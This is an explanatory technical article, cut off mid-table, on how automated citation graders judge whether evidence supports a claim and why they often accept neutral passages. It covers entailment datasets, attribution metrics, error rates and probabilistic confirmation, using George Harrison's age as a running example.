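# Automated graders that mistake neutral evidence for supporting evidence

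## What a citation grader is asked to decide

A citation grader is a program that judges whether a cited source supports a claim. Developers build graders because language models now write long answers full of citations, and few people have time to open the links. The grader receives a *claim* (the statement being tested) and *evidence* (the passage to compare it with), and returns a verdict. Graders sometimes reject good citations and accept bad ones. A bad citation is easy to miss when the passage is on the claim's topic and doesn't contradict it, but gives a reader no reason to think the claim is true.

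*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) uses the claim "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." Suppose a system cites one of these passages for it.

- The birthday passage: "George Harrison, born on 25 February 1943, was the lead guitarist of the Beatles. His first solo album, Wonderwall Music, came out in November 1968."
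- The 1970 passage: "Wonderwall Music, George Harrison's first solo album, came out in November 1970, when he was 27."
- The guitarist passage: "George Harrison won worldwide fame as the lead guitarist of the Beatles. Wonderwall Music was his first solo album."

The birthday passage condenses a Wikipedia paragraph that Rashkin and colleagues use. The other two are inventions, and the 1970 passage is false.

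The birthday passage never gives Harrison's age, but a reader can calculate that he turned 25 in February 1968, before the album came out that November. So the passage *entails* the claim, meaning that a reader who accepts the passage would conclude that the claim is true. The 1970 passage *contradicts* the claim, since the two cannot both be true. The guitarist passage is *neutral* because it neither entails nor contradicts the claim. It is accurate and concerns the right man and record, but a reader who believed all of it still wouldn't know how old Harrison was.

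None of these labels depends on whether the evidence is true. The false 1970 passage entails the false claim that Harrison was 27, so a grader should accept that pair.

*Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) defines the labels by truth values. If the evidence is true, an entailed claim must be true, a contradicted claim must be false, and a neutral claim could be either. The paper also offers linguistic tests for telling entailment from neutral. One test joins the two sentences with an expression of doubt. "Wonderwall Music was Harrison's first solo album, but I am not sure whether he was 25 at the time" is an ordinary thing to say, so the pair is neutral. If the birthday passage is put in front, the doubt sounds odd, because the speaker could work out his age by subtraction.

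### From two labels to three

Researchers studied this judgement long before anyone graded citations. In 2005 Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini turned it into a competition, the Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge, under the PASCAL research network. Their paper in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) describes pairs of short texts. Each pair was labelled True if people would infer the second text from the first, and False otherwise. For instance, a text about a visit to Peugeot's car factory entails that Peugeot manufactures cars.

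Annotators marked inferences as True if they were very probable, even if they weren't certain. One text describes a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. He could have died of his wounds in 1994, but the annotators labelled the pair True. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* still defines entailment by whether a typical human reader of the text "would infer that H is most likely true", where H is the hypothesis.

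*Contradictions and Justifications* (Voorhees, 2008) objects that the False label lumped together hypotheses that contradict the text and hypotheses that the text fails to establish. To separate the two, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had run an optional pilot in 2007 with the answers YES, NO and UNKNOWN, which Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007) describe in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*. The three-way decision became the main task a year later. *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, reports a test set of 1,000 pairs, of which 50% were entailments, 35% unknown and 15% contradictions. An unknown pair can come close to entailment. In one, the text reports that a tornado killed four people at an Iowa boy scout camp where dozens of scouts had gathered, and the hypothesis is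 that the tornado killed four boy scouts. That may well be true, but the four could have included adults.

These sets were too small to train neural networks. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced one that was large enough, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. Crowd workers read the caption of a photo, without seeing the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample answers were that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and that the pets are sitting on a couch. The captions that might be true became the neutral class, so neutral in SNLI typically means a plausible addition to the scene. When other workers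 relabelled a tenth of the pairs, they agreed least about neutral, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.60, against 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) extended the method to 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. Most people call this corpus MultiNLI.

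Fact-checking has its own three labels. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims by altering Wikipedia sentences. Annotators then labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo, asking themselves whether the selected sentences alone gave strong reason to believe it. Under the cautious instructions, "Shakira is Canadian" is labelled NotEnoughInfo when the evidence calls her a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships. One difference from neutral is that NotEnoughInfo meant nothing in Wikipedia would settle the claim, whereas neutral describes a claim's relation to one particular passage.

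### Attribution

Text written by language models changed the question, because a developer checking a citation mostly wants to know whether the source supports the claim. Rashkin and colleagues defined *Attributable to Identified Sources* (AIS) for that purpose. A claim is attributable to a source if a generic hearer would, "with a chosen level of confidence", affirm the sentence "According to the source, [claim]". The source must support every part of the claim. "According to the birthday passage, George Harrison was 25 years old when Wonderwall Music came out" is true. The sentence becomes false if the guitarist passage is the source, even though that passage and the claim are both true.

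The claim must make sense on its own, so an answer such as "he was 25 years old" first needs rewriting to name the man and the album. The definition allows inference, including arithmetic. Rashkin and colleagues give the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as evidence that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. They list this as a hard case because the hearer must also know which films make up the trilogy. They leave the reliability of the source to separate measures.

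AIS has only two outcomes. The 1970 passage and the guitarist passage both fail, and the verdict does not record why.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, trace most current citation metrics back to this framework. They write its automatic version as

$$r_i = \text{NLI}(\text{concat}(C_i), R_i),$$

where $R_i$ is a sentence of the answer and $C_i$ the set of passages cited for it. The grader joins the passages together and checks whether they entail the sentence, which gives 1 or 0. Researchers call the result citation recall. For citation precision the grader looks at each cited passage separately. Xu and colleagues think support is too narrow a measure of a good citation, since it ignores whether a better source was available, but support is what nearly everybody scores.

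Older datasets with three labels were converted to two. For example, *TRUE* (2022), a re-evaluation of consistency metrics, counts FEVER's supported claims as consistent and all others as inconsistent.

### Two families of grader

An NLI model is a classifier trained for natural language inference on corpora such as SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER. It receives evidence and a claim, and returns probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction. It takes no instructions, so it uses the notion of support it learned from the labels in its training data.

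An LLM judge is a general language model prompted with the claim, the evidence and written instructions. It returns text that contains the verdict.

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C, 2026) tested both kinds of grader, an NLI model and LLM judges, on the same scientific claims, with the five most relevant sentences of the source as evidence. The NLI model received one sentence at a time and produced three probabilities for each, and a formula merged the five sets into one verdict per claim. The LLM judges received all five sentences together and were instructed to use no outside knowledge and to answer "Support" only if the evidence clearly supported the claim.

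The difference matters for the Harrison claim. His birth date and the album's release date are in separate sentences of the birthday passage, and neither sentence entails the claim alone. A correctly working model that checks the sentences one at a time should therefore label both neutral.

An LLM judge's prompt defines what counts as "support", and prompts vary a good deal. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a training method for research agents, includes a citation precision prompt that rates a snippet "Relevant" if it supports some key points of the statement and "Irrelevant" if it is almost unrelated. The guitarist passage supports one point of the Harrison claim, that the album is his, so a judge that follows the prompt exactly would probably pass it, and that would hardly be the judge's mistake.

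Some graders fall between the families. *MiniCheck* (2024) fine-tunes small language models on entailment data and synthetic examples to produce a single support score, and accepts the claim if the score exceeds 0.5. Its training data combines neutral and contradiction into one "unsupported" class.

### Counting the errors

For most purposes, a grader's output reduces to accept or reject. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) write the grader as a function $\mathcal{A}(d,c) \to \{0,1\}$ of a document $d$ and a claim $c$, and compare its answers with *gold labels*, the human verdicts. Suppose a grader checks 100 claims, with these invented results.

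| Gold label | Claims | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed (supported) | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Neutral | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Contradicted | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| All unsupported | 40 | 16 | 24 |

The *true positive rate* (TPR), also called recall, is the share of supported claims that the grader accepts. The *true negative rate* (TNR), or specificity, is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two:

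$$\text{TPR} = \tfrac{54}{60} = 0.90, \qquad \text{TNR} = \tfrac{24}{40} = 0.60, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = 0.75.$$

The *false acceptance rate*, which is one minus the true negative rate, is 0.40 here. This grader is also lenient, accepting 70 claims when 60 are acceptable under the gold labels.

A second grader might accept only 36 of the 60 supported claims and 4 of the 40 unsupported ones, or 40 claims in all. Its true positive rate is 0.60 and its true negative rate is 0.90, so its balanced accuracy is again 0.75 and the two graders tie on a leaderboard. Godbole and Jia found nearly this situation on ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions written by experts. GPT-4-turbo had a true positive rate of 68% and a true negative rate of 53%, and a smaller specialised grader, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, matched its balanced accuracy with the two rates roughly swapped.

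Removing the table's middle rows also hides how much the true negative rate depends on the mix of neutral and contradicted pairs. The invented grader accepts half of the neutral pairs and a tenth of the contradicted ones. On a test set with 10 neutral and 30 contradicted pairs, it would accept 5 and 3, and its true negative rate would rise from 0.60 to 0.80 with no change to the grader. Readers therefore can't tell from a single figure for unsupported claims how a grader treats neutral evidence, unless they know the mix. Contradicted pairs can also be harder than neutral ones. In the 2007 pilot, by Voorhees's count, the competing systems answered YES on 24% of the UNKNOWN pairs and 40% of the contradictions.

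### Where graders work now

Citation graders were first used in benchmarks. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the same NLI model to pick out the source passages that count as support and then to score citations, and it acknowledges that errors in the two steps can be correlated. Results can depend heavily on the choice of grader. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five graders on the same answers from AI research assistants, and the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

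Goo and colleagues also use a grader as a filter between the assistant and the reader. The grader checks each cited sentence against its passage. If the check fails, the filter searches the other retrieved passages for one that supports the sentence, runs the grader on that candidate, and moves the citation there if the candidate passes. Sentences that the filter cannot repair go to the reader with a flag. If the grader wrongly accepts a citation at the first check, the filter neither repairs nor flags the sentence.

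The newest use of citation graders, and the one where their errors have the widest effect, is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever output gets a high score. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to WebGPT, where the reward came from human preferences between cited answers, and to a 2022 system by Menick and colleagues, where a dedicated model judged whether each quotation supported its claim. LLM judges have since taken over much of this work. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) breaks a hard search question into small factual statements and rewards an agent for each one it backs with cited web content. In *DR Tulu* (2025), an LLM judge rates the passages cited for each claim as full support (1), partial support (0.5) or no support (0), and the ratings feed into the reward. If the judge rates the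 guitarist passage as partial support for Harrison's age, the citation gets half a point.

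## Entailment, partial evidence and mere compatibility

When people say that a source supports a claim, they can mean at least four things. Take again the claim that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out.

- The evidence entails the claim. The birthday passage does, because a reader can work out his age from the dates.
- The evidence entails part of the claim. The guitarist passage establishes that the album is Harrison's and leaves his age open.
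- The evidence makes the claim more probable. "Harrison was still in his twenties when the album came out" rules out 30 and above, so 25 becomes a better guess.
- The evidence doesn't conflict with the claim. "Harrison studied the sitar with Ravi Shankar" is compatible with his having been 25, and equally with his having been 60.

A passage that entails a claim also entails its parts, normally raises its probability, and doesn't conflict with it. But a passage can entail some of a claim's parts, raise its probability, or be compatible with it without entailing it. A grader that checked only for conflict would accept every good citation and so have an excellent true positive rate, but it would also accept the sitar passage.

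Requiring a passage to be on topic does not ensure that it entails the claim. Glickman and Dagan (2005), in *A Probabilistic Setting and Lexical Cooccurrence Model for Textual Entailment*, searched a Reuters news archive for paragraphs that contained each content word of a claim or a related word. With no further ranking of the results, human judges found that only 46% of the paragraphs they checked entailed the claim.

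### Raising a probability and making it high

Bayes' rule gives the third sense a number. Write $h$ for the claim and $e$ for the evidence:

$$\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(\neg h\mid e)} = \frac{P(h)}{P(\neg h)} \times \frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \neg h)}.$$

The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.5 that Harrison was 25, and thinks there is a one in three chance that he was some other age in his twenties if he wasn't 25. The twenties passage is certain to be right if the claim is true and has a one in three chance of being right if it is false, so the ratio is 3. The odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, which is a probability of 0.75. The sitar passage is equally likely either way, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5. An NLI annotator may well call both passages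 neutral, since neither settles his age.

| Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 0.5 | Probability, starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 |

The top row is contradiction and the bottom row is strict entailment, where the evidence could not be true if the claim were false. Any row in between can be labeled neutral, including the second, where the evidence counts against the claim but is still compatible with it.

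The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word *firmness* for how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence. Philosophers now use *relevance* for how much the evidence changed that probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) illustrates the difference with a positive test for a very rare disease. If one person in a thousand has the disease, and a positive result is 20 times as likely in people who have it as in people who don't, a positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to about 2%. The result is therefore relevant, even though the patient is still almost certainly healthy.

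Citations more often have the opposite problem, in which the claim is already probable without the evidence. A reader who is 99% sure that Harrison was 25 will still be 99% sure after reading the sitar passage. A grader that measured only how probable the claim is, given the passage, would accept the passage as a source.

A grader that requires only a rise in probability will also make mistakes. The twenties passage raises the probability of 25, of 26 and of 27, so the grader would approve three incompatible ages based on one sentence. The encyclopedia gives a medical example, in which the failure of an antibiotic lends some support to several rival viral diagnoses. If the final probability must also exceed one half, at most one of the rivals can pass.

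A citation standard therefore needs both conditions, and Glickman and Dagan reached roughly the same conclusion in 2005. They say a text "probabilistically entails" a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, and add that applications would typically need the resulting probability to be high as well. For example, "John was born in France" makes it much more likely that John speaks French, but doesn't strictly entail it.

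How much a piece of evidence supports a claim has no agreed answer, because the standard measures rank cases differently. By likelihood ratio, the disease test (20) is far stronger than the twenties passage (3). By the plain difference in probability, the passage wins, with a gain of 0.25 against 0.02. A third measure, which some philosophers favour as a definition of partial entailment, takes the share of the remaining distance to certainty that the evidence covers:

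$$Z = \frac{P(h\mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}.$$

This formula applies when the evidence raises the probability. The twenties passage scores 0.5, and evidence that entails a claim always scores 1.

### Probabilities behind the labels

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, measured what the three labels hide. They took 61,597 pairs from SNLI, the photo-caption corpus, and had crowd workers set a slider to the probability that the second sentence was true given the first. Two or three workers rated each pair, and the researchers averaged the scores. One premise was "A man is singing into a microphone." SNLI has these five captions for it, all neutral:

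| Caption | Mean probability |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song. | 15% |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

A pair labelled entailment, with the premise that a boy hits a ball with a bat and the hypothesis that a kid is playing in a baseball game, got 78%. No single cut-off can reproduce those labels, because it would have to be at most 78% to include the baseball pair and above 95% to exclude the song pair. The averages by label are still in the expected order, at 0.93 for entailment, 0.43 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction.

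These scores measure firmness, which is how probable a caption is given the evidence, rather than how much the evidence raised that probability. The anthem caption scores 0.6%, even though learning that a man is singing into a microphone surely makes it more likely than it was before.

*No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato, 2023) describes several problems with the scores. Scores for neutral pairs span the whole scale but cluster near zero, possibly because workers didn't know whether to put an unsupported claim at the bottom or in the middle. Some scores look like mistakes. For a premise about a woman sitting on a ledge, "A man sits on a ledge" averaged 0.88, although four of the five SNLI annotators had called it a contradiction. The published data contain only averages, so a score of 0.5 could come from two workers who both chose the middle or two who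 chose opposite ends.

### Several situations under one label

That last complaint leads to the paper's main proposal. Nighojkar and colleagues think an annotator can choose neutral for two quite different reasons. The annotator finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction in a *true neutral* pair, but strong reasons for both in a *conflicting neutral* pair. Their example of a conflicting neutral pair is about which way two embracing people are facing. The two face opposite ways in an ordinary embrace, but the same way if one holds the other from behind.

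Under Bayes' rule, both kinds can leave a reader at 0.5. The sitar passage does so because its likelihood ratio is 1. An invented passage might report that Harrison's birth certificate puts his age at 25 and the record company's press release puts it at 24. If the likelihood ratios for these two items are 9 and 1/9, their product is 1 and the reader returns to 0.5. Someone checking a citation would still want to know that the source contains a dispute.

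The distinction between two kinds of neutral is convincing as analysis, but the experiment behind it is weaker. No inference dataset records why annotators chose neutral, so Nighojkar and colleagues used how much annotators agreed as a stand-in. They trained five language models to sort pairs into four classes. The models separated the classes better when the researchers split neutral into high-agreement and low-agreement pairs than when they put all low-agreement pairs into a fourth class called "disagreement". But splitting entailment or contradiction in the same way also worked better than using the "disagreement" class, so the result is stronger evidence against that class than for two kinds of neutral.

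Jiang and de Marneffe point out in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) that a split vote can mean either that all the readers find the same inference uncertain, or that each reader is certain but they have pictured different contexts.

*Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo, 2026) groups neutral pairs by why the evidence does not entail the claim. In some pairs, the two sentences are unrelated. In others, pragmatics blocks the inference, which means the obstacle is how people use language and not what the words mean. In a third group, the claim is more specific than the evidence.

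Glickman and Dagan give an example of pragmatic blocking. Most people whose father was born in Italy were born there themselves, so the fact behind "His father was born in Italy" raises the probability of "He was born in Italy". But writers seldom mention a father's birthplace unless the child was born somewhere else, so the writer's decision to mention it lowers that probability.

Over-specific claims are probably the most difficult of the three for a grader, because nearly everything in them matches the evidence. "A blonde woman is walking" entails "A person is walking", but the reverse doesn't hold, because the person might not be a woman. Torres-Moreno and colleagues built a classifier with 17 features. One of them takes the share of the claim's concepts that the evidence covers and adds a tenth of the share that are more specific than the evidence, a weight they found by trial on development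 data. If three of a claim's four concepts match and the fourth is too specific, this feature comes to 0.775 out of 1 even though the pair is neutral, so the other features have to correct for it.

Negation reverses the direction of entailment, as Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) note in *Local Textual Inference*. "Bill didn't kill John" entails "Bill didn't murder John", which has the more specific verb. Counting matching words can't show which sentence entails the other.

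### Hard cases

The simplest way to make a claim too specific is to add a detail. Suppose the passage dates the album to November 1968 and the claim dates it to 1 November 1968. Before reading the passage, someone gives the month a probability of 0.5 and the day, independently, 0.2, so the whole claim has a probability of 0.1. The passage makes the month certain, which doubles the probability of the whole claim to 0.2 (a likelihood ratio of 2.25), but the probability of the day is still 0.2. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that adding an irrelevant statement weakens the confirmation without removing it. A grader that rewards any rise in probability will therefore accept whatever detail a language model adds to a well-sourced fact.

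Under Rashkin and colleagues' annotation guidelines, an answer is not fully attributable if it changes "even only slight details" of the source. Other annotators have been less strict. Those for the first RTE challenge marked "Hippopotamus attacks human" as following from a text about hippos coming into conflict with people. Zaenen and colleagues list this as a plain error, because a conflict need not be an attack.

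Restating an association as a cause looks like a smaller step but does more damage. Suppose a survey finds that coffee drinkers have lower rates of depression, and a grader is checking the claim that coffee prevents depression. One would expect the survey's finding if the claim were true, so the entailment runs from the claim to the evidence rather than from the evidence to the claim. Hypothetico-deductivism, an old theory of confirmation, counts a successful prediction of this sort as support. A common repair is to require that the evidence would have been unlikely if the hypothesis were false. The survey does poorly on this test because healthier people might drink more coffee for other reasons. With invented figures, a survey might find the association with probability 0.9 if coffee prevents depression and 0.6 if it doesn't. The ratio is 1.5, so a reader who initially gave the claim a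 probability of 0.5 would raise it to 0.6. A controlled trial might cut the second figure to 0.05, which would take the same reader from 0.5 to about 0.95.

It is harder to decide which background knowledge to allow, since almost every inference needs some. *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?* (2018) includes a pair that requires readers to know that a river that floods overflows its banks. Inferring Harrison's age requires knowing how calendars work. Zaenen and colleagues accept shared knowledge of that kind, along with stable facts such as Baghdad being in Iraq, but they found the RTE labels inconsistent about other knowledge. The annotators allowed inferences that relied on knowing that BSE stands for bovine spongiform encephalopathy, but not ones that relied on knowing that "Teen Spirit" is short for the Nirvana song "Smells Like Teen Spirit".

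In such cases, confirmation theory allows the evidence to entail the claim together with background knowledge, $k$, provided that $k$ doesn't entail the claim alone. Knowing which three films make up *The Lord of the Rings* meets this condition, because a reader still needs the source for the running times. A grader's memorised knowledge of Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date fails it, because that knowledge already entails the claim. The claim would then follow with any passage, including the one about the sitar.

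Some sentences depend on context for their meaning, such as "He was 25 years old". Rashkin and colleagues call the rewritten, self-contained version an *explicature*. It needs more than the name, because "George Harrison was 25 years old" still lacks a date, and without one, his birth date alone would entail that he was 25 at some point. Their annotators decide whether an answer is understandable before they see the source. Rashkin and colleagues found this order crucial for keeping the judgements strict, and suggest that people who can see the source may use it to fill gaps in the answer.

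Most automatic graders skip this step and run the NLI model on each sentence as it stands, because rewriting every sentence is costly, according to Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025) in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*. In their own test, which keeps the context, they delete a citation from a generated explanation and ask human or automatic annotators which sentences it belongs to. LLM judges agreed with people better than NLI models did.

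The context in which a claim appears in the evidence also affects what the evidence entails. "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" commits the writer to the claim that Ames was a successful spy and so entails it, whereas "According to the press, Ames was a successful spy" does neither.

### The price of a strict standard

Rashkin and colleagues tell annotators to apply the "according to" test strictly, with no assumptions beyond what the text conveys. This excludes the hippo attack and the coffee claim, but also many inferences that any sensible reader would accept. Crowd workers put the probability that two girls on an amusement park ride are screaming at 0.91, yet SNLI labels that pair neutral. If Sue writes that she has four children, readers conclude that she doesn't have five, although strictly she could. Zaenen and colleagues would count that inference as legitimate unless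 the text cancels it. A talk in Stanford University's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision* set the goal of drawing conclusions as a human would, using whatever common sense that takes.

There is still a decent argument for strictness, because small chances of error add up over a long answer. If an answer contains ten claims, each with a source that makes it 95% probable, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

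But "strict" has no exact definition. Kalouli and colleagues (2023) proposed reading inference pairs either strictly or loosely. If a woman is cutting a tomato, the loose reading lets us infer that she is slicing it, but the strict reading doesn't, because she might be cutting it into squares. Nighojkar and colleagues object that this moves the problem from defining "neutral" to defining "strictly logical", which Kalouli and colleagues leave undefined. The AIS definition requires "a chosen level of confidence", which makes it explicit that someone has to choose that level.

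A strict entailment standard works worst for general claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits David Hume with the observation that many rival hypotheses usually remain compatible with all the evidence anyone has. Telescope sightings were crucial evidence for Newton's law of gravitation, but no set of sightings entails it. Under a strict standard, a writer can support a general claim only by citing a source that asserts it. A grader would then accept a sentence in which researchers overstate their findings but reject the table of data behind it.

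## Two labels, three labels or a scale

Most citation graders output only yes or no, so they must count neutral evidence as one or the other. Developers can choose between two cutoffs. The *support cut* passes only supported claims, so neutral claims fail along with contradicted ones. The *consistency cut* fails only contradicted claims, so neutral claims pass along with supported ones.

Take 100 claims again, with 60 entailed, 30 neutral and 10 contradicted. A grader that never makes a mistake accepts 60% of them under the support cut and 90% under the consistency cut, so a developer could truthfully report either figure for the same citations.

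The scores become misleading when a grader applies one cut and the gold labels follow the other. A grader that spots every contradiction and accepts everything else has a true positive rate of 1 against gold labels for support. But it also accepts the 30 neutral claims among the 40 unsupported ones, so its true negative rate is 0.25 and its balanced accuracy is 0.625. On a test set with 10 neutral and 30 contradicted claims, the same grader would have a high balanced accuracy of 0.875, even though it can't recognise neutral evidence.

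### What "consistent" means in the benchmarks

*TRUE* calls a text factually consistent if all its facts are consistent with the facts in the source, which suggests the consistency cut. In ordinary English, the guitarist passage is consistent with Harrison having been 25. But when *TRUE* converted older datasets to two labels, it followed the support cut and counted neutral claims as inconsistent. One of its examples of inconsistency pairs the claim that Ron Weasley is a President with a sentence that only identifies him as a character in the Harry Potter series. A developer who copies the word "consistent" into a prompt for an LLM judge, without the conversion rules that make it mean "supported", may well get the consistency cut instead.

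*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) presents ALCE, a benchmark that scores citation recall by entailment. Neutral evidence therefore gets no credit, which leaves less room to mistake it for supporting evidence.

*MiniCheck* also separates supported claims from all others. Its benchmark combines ten datasets with different labels, and only the top label in each counts as "supported". All other labels, including "partially supported", "incomplete", "irrelevant" and "refute", become "unsupported". *MiniCheck* does not keep contradiction as a separate class because contradictions are rare in its data, so false acceptances on this benchmark are usually cases of missing or partial support.

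The consistency cut is appropriate for some tasks. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts language model errors into 11 types, including "baseless information", which the source neither states nor denies. It counts baseless information as an error only in tasks that require the model to stick to its source. A model that writes a story from a prompt, for example, is supposed to add things. A citation tells the reader that the source backs the sentence, so the support cut is the right one for citations.

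### The case for two labels

Two labels match the final decision, which is whether to accept or reject the citation. *TRUE* (2022) adds that binary labels make it easy to compare graders across summaries, dialogue and fact-checking. It also argues that text generators were still too unreliable at the time for finer labels to be worthwhile, and points out that machine translation had adopted detailed error labels only after years of improvement. By that reasoning, the case for finer labels gets stronger as language models get better at citing.

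The main drawback of two labels is that they lose information, as ALCE's citation precision shows. It counts a passage as irrelevant if the passage can't support the sentence alone and the remaining passages still can. Suppose a model cites both the birthday passage and the guitarist passage for Harrison's age. Only the birthday passage is enough alone, so ALCE marks the guitarist passage as irrelevant, even though it confirms whose album it was. If the model cites only the guitarist passage, the citation scores 0 on both recall and precision, just as the sitar passage would. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks partial support.

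### Why a claim failed

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, proposed three labels for citations, under the name AttrScore:

- *Attributable*: the reference fully supports the answer.
- *Extrapolatory*: the reference lacks the information needed to validate the answer.
- *Contradictory*: the answer contradicts the reference.

These labels correspond to entailment, neutral and contradiction. In one of the paper's examples, an answer gives Germany's 2020 unemployment rate as 4.31% but cites a page that gives 3.81%, so the label is contradictory. In another, an answer gives a petrol price for California but cites an article that gives the national average and no figure for California, so the label is extrapolatory.

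The argument for the extra label is that the two failures need different repairs. The German figure needs correcting, while the Californian one may be right but needs a better source. A filter like the one Goo and colleagues built, which looks for another passage whenever a check fails, would be no help with the German figure and might find a bad source that gives the same wrong number.

The 2023 graders were poor at using the contradictory label. Yue and colleagues tested them on 242 examples from the search engine New Bing. GPT-4, with no examples in its prompt, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 87 for attributable, 90 for extrapolatory and 45 for contradictory. Graders most often mistook contradictory pairs for attributable ones. In one case, the average salary was \$131,930 in the answer and \$132,147 in the source, and GPT-4 accepted the citation because the numbers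 were close. Merging extrapolatory and contradictory into one label wouldn't remove that error, because the grader would still have accepted a citation it should have rejected.

Merging labels does remove other errors. *MuSciClaims* (2025) tests how well models check claims against scientific figures, using the labels support, neutral and contradict. When neutral and contradict were merged, precision and recall were higher for the merged class than for either class alone. The models often recognized that a figure didn't support a claim but confused neutral with contradict.

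Raw scores exaggerate how much harder it is to choose among more verdicts. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) tests fact-checking on evidence drawn from published fact-checks. In its tests, Llama-3.3-70B had a macro-F1 (the average F1 across classes) of 0.74 with two verdicts and 0.35 with five. But always guessing the most common verdict scores 0.39 with two and 0.10 with five, so the model's lead over guessing fell only from 0.35 to 0.25. The two-verdict version also leaves out the half-true claims, which are presumably some of the hardest.

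### Full, partial and no support

Yue and colleagues chose error types over an existing scheme that grades citations by how much of the statement they support. The two schemes both have three labels, but they separate different things. Here is how the four Harrison passages would come out:

| Passage | Support cut | Consistency cut | AttrScore | Degree of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | Accept | Accept | Attributable | Full |
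| Guitarist | Reject | Accept | Extrapolatory | Partial |
| Sitar | Reject | Accept | Extrapolatory | None |
| 1970 | Reject | Reject | Contradictory | Partial |

The 1970 passage counts as partial support because it confirms that the album is Harrison's but gives the wrong age for him. A developer who sees "partial" can't tell whether the rest of the claim is missing from the source or contradicted by it. AttrScore has the opposite problem, because it can't distinguish a passage that covers half the claim from one that covers none of it. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) uses four labels (supportive, insufficient, contradictory and irrelevant), so each of the four passages would probably get a different label.

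*Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether automatic metrics could detect partial support. It used 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from generative search engines such as BingChat. Human assessors had marked 6,616 as full support, 1,445 as partial and 4,620 as none. One partially supported statement was that Macquarie Island, off the coast of Tasmania, is Australia's most humid place. The cited source confirmed the humidity but not the location. Most of the cited web pages were too long for the metrics, so the researchers cut them into chunks of up to 150 words and used the sentences the assessors had marked as evidence to find the supporting chunks.

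None of the established metrics could return three labels, so Zhang and colleagues compared the support levels two at a time. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, meaning the chance that a metric scores a random pair from the better-supported group above a random pair from the other group. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Metric | Full v. none | Full v. partial | Partial v. none |
|---|---|---|---|
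| AutoAIS (NLI model) | 92.6% | 82.3% | 73.9% |
| AlignScore (NLI model) | 90.8% | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| BERTScore (text similarity) | 91.6% | 75.9% | 78.7% |
| GPT-3.5, scoring 0, 1 or 2 | 57.8% | 52.8% | 55.5% |

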